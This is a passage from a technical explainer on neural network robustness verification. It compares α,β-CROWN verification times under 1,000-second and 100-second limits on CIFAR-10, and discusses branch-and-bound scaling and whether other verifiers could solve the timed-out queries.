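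Raising the time limit would help only slowly. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos also ran α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds, then checked what would have happened with a limit of 100 seconds. On CIFAR-10, with a maximum pixel change of 2/255, the shorter limit reduced the total verification time as follows.

| Training method | Limit of 1,000 s | Limit of 100 s | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 1,311 hours | 208 hours | 84% |
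| SABR | 1,585 hours | 227 hours | 86% |

The set of networks with the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and proven robustness stayed the same. About 85% of the computing time therefore hadn't affected the comparison. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos describe the saving as more than tenfold, but in these two examples it was between sixfold and sevenfold. On Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images, they needed a limit of 250 seconds to get the same result.

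This fits the exponential growth of branch-and-bound's running time, since ten times as much time allows only a little over three more levels of splitting. It also makes it less likely that the competition's limits of a few minutes stopped α,β-CROWN shortly before it would have finished a large number of proofs.

Both studies used only α,β-CROWN for the long runs, so they do not show whether another method could decide the remaining queries. Kaulen's benchmark, which includes 18 of the timed-out queries, provides weak evidence against this, because Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each solved fewer of its instances in 2026 than α,β-CROWN did. Both tools also search with computed bounds on a GPU, so testing an exact solver on the hardest queries, with the same tuning and several hours to run, would be more informative.
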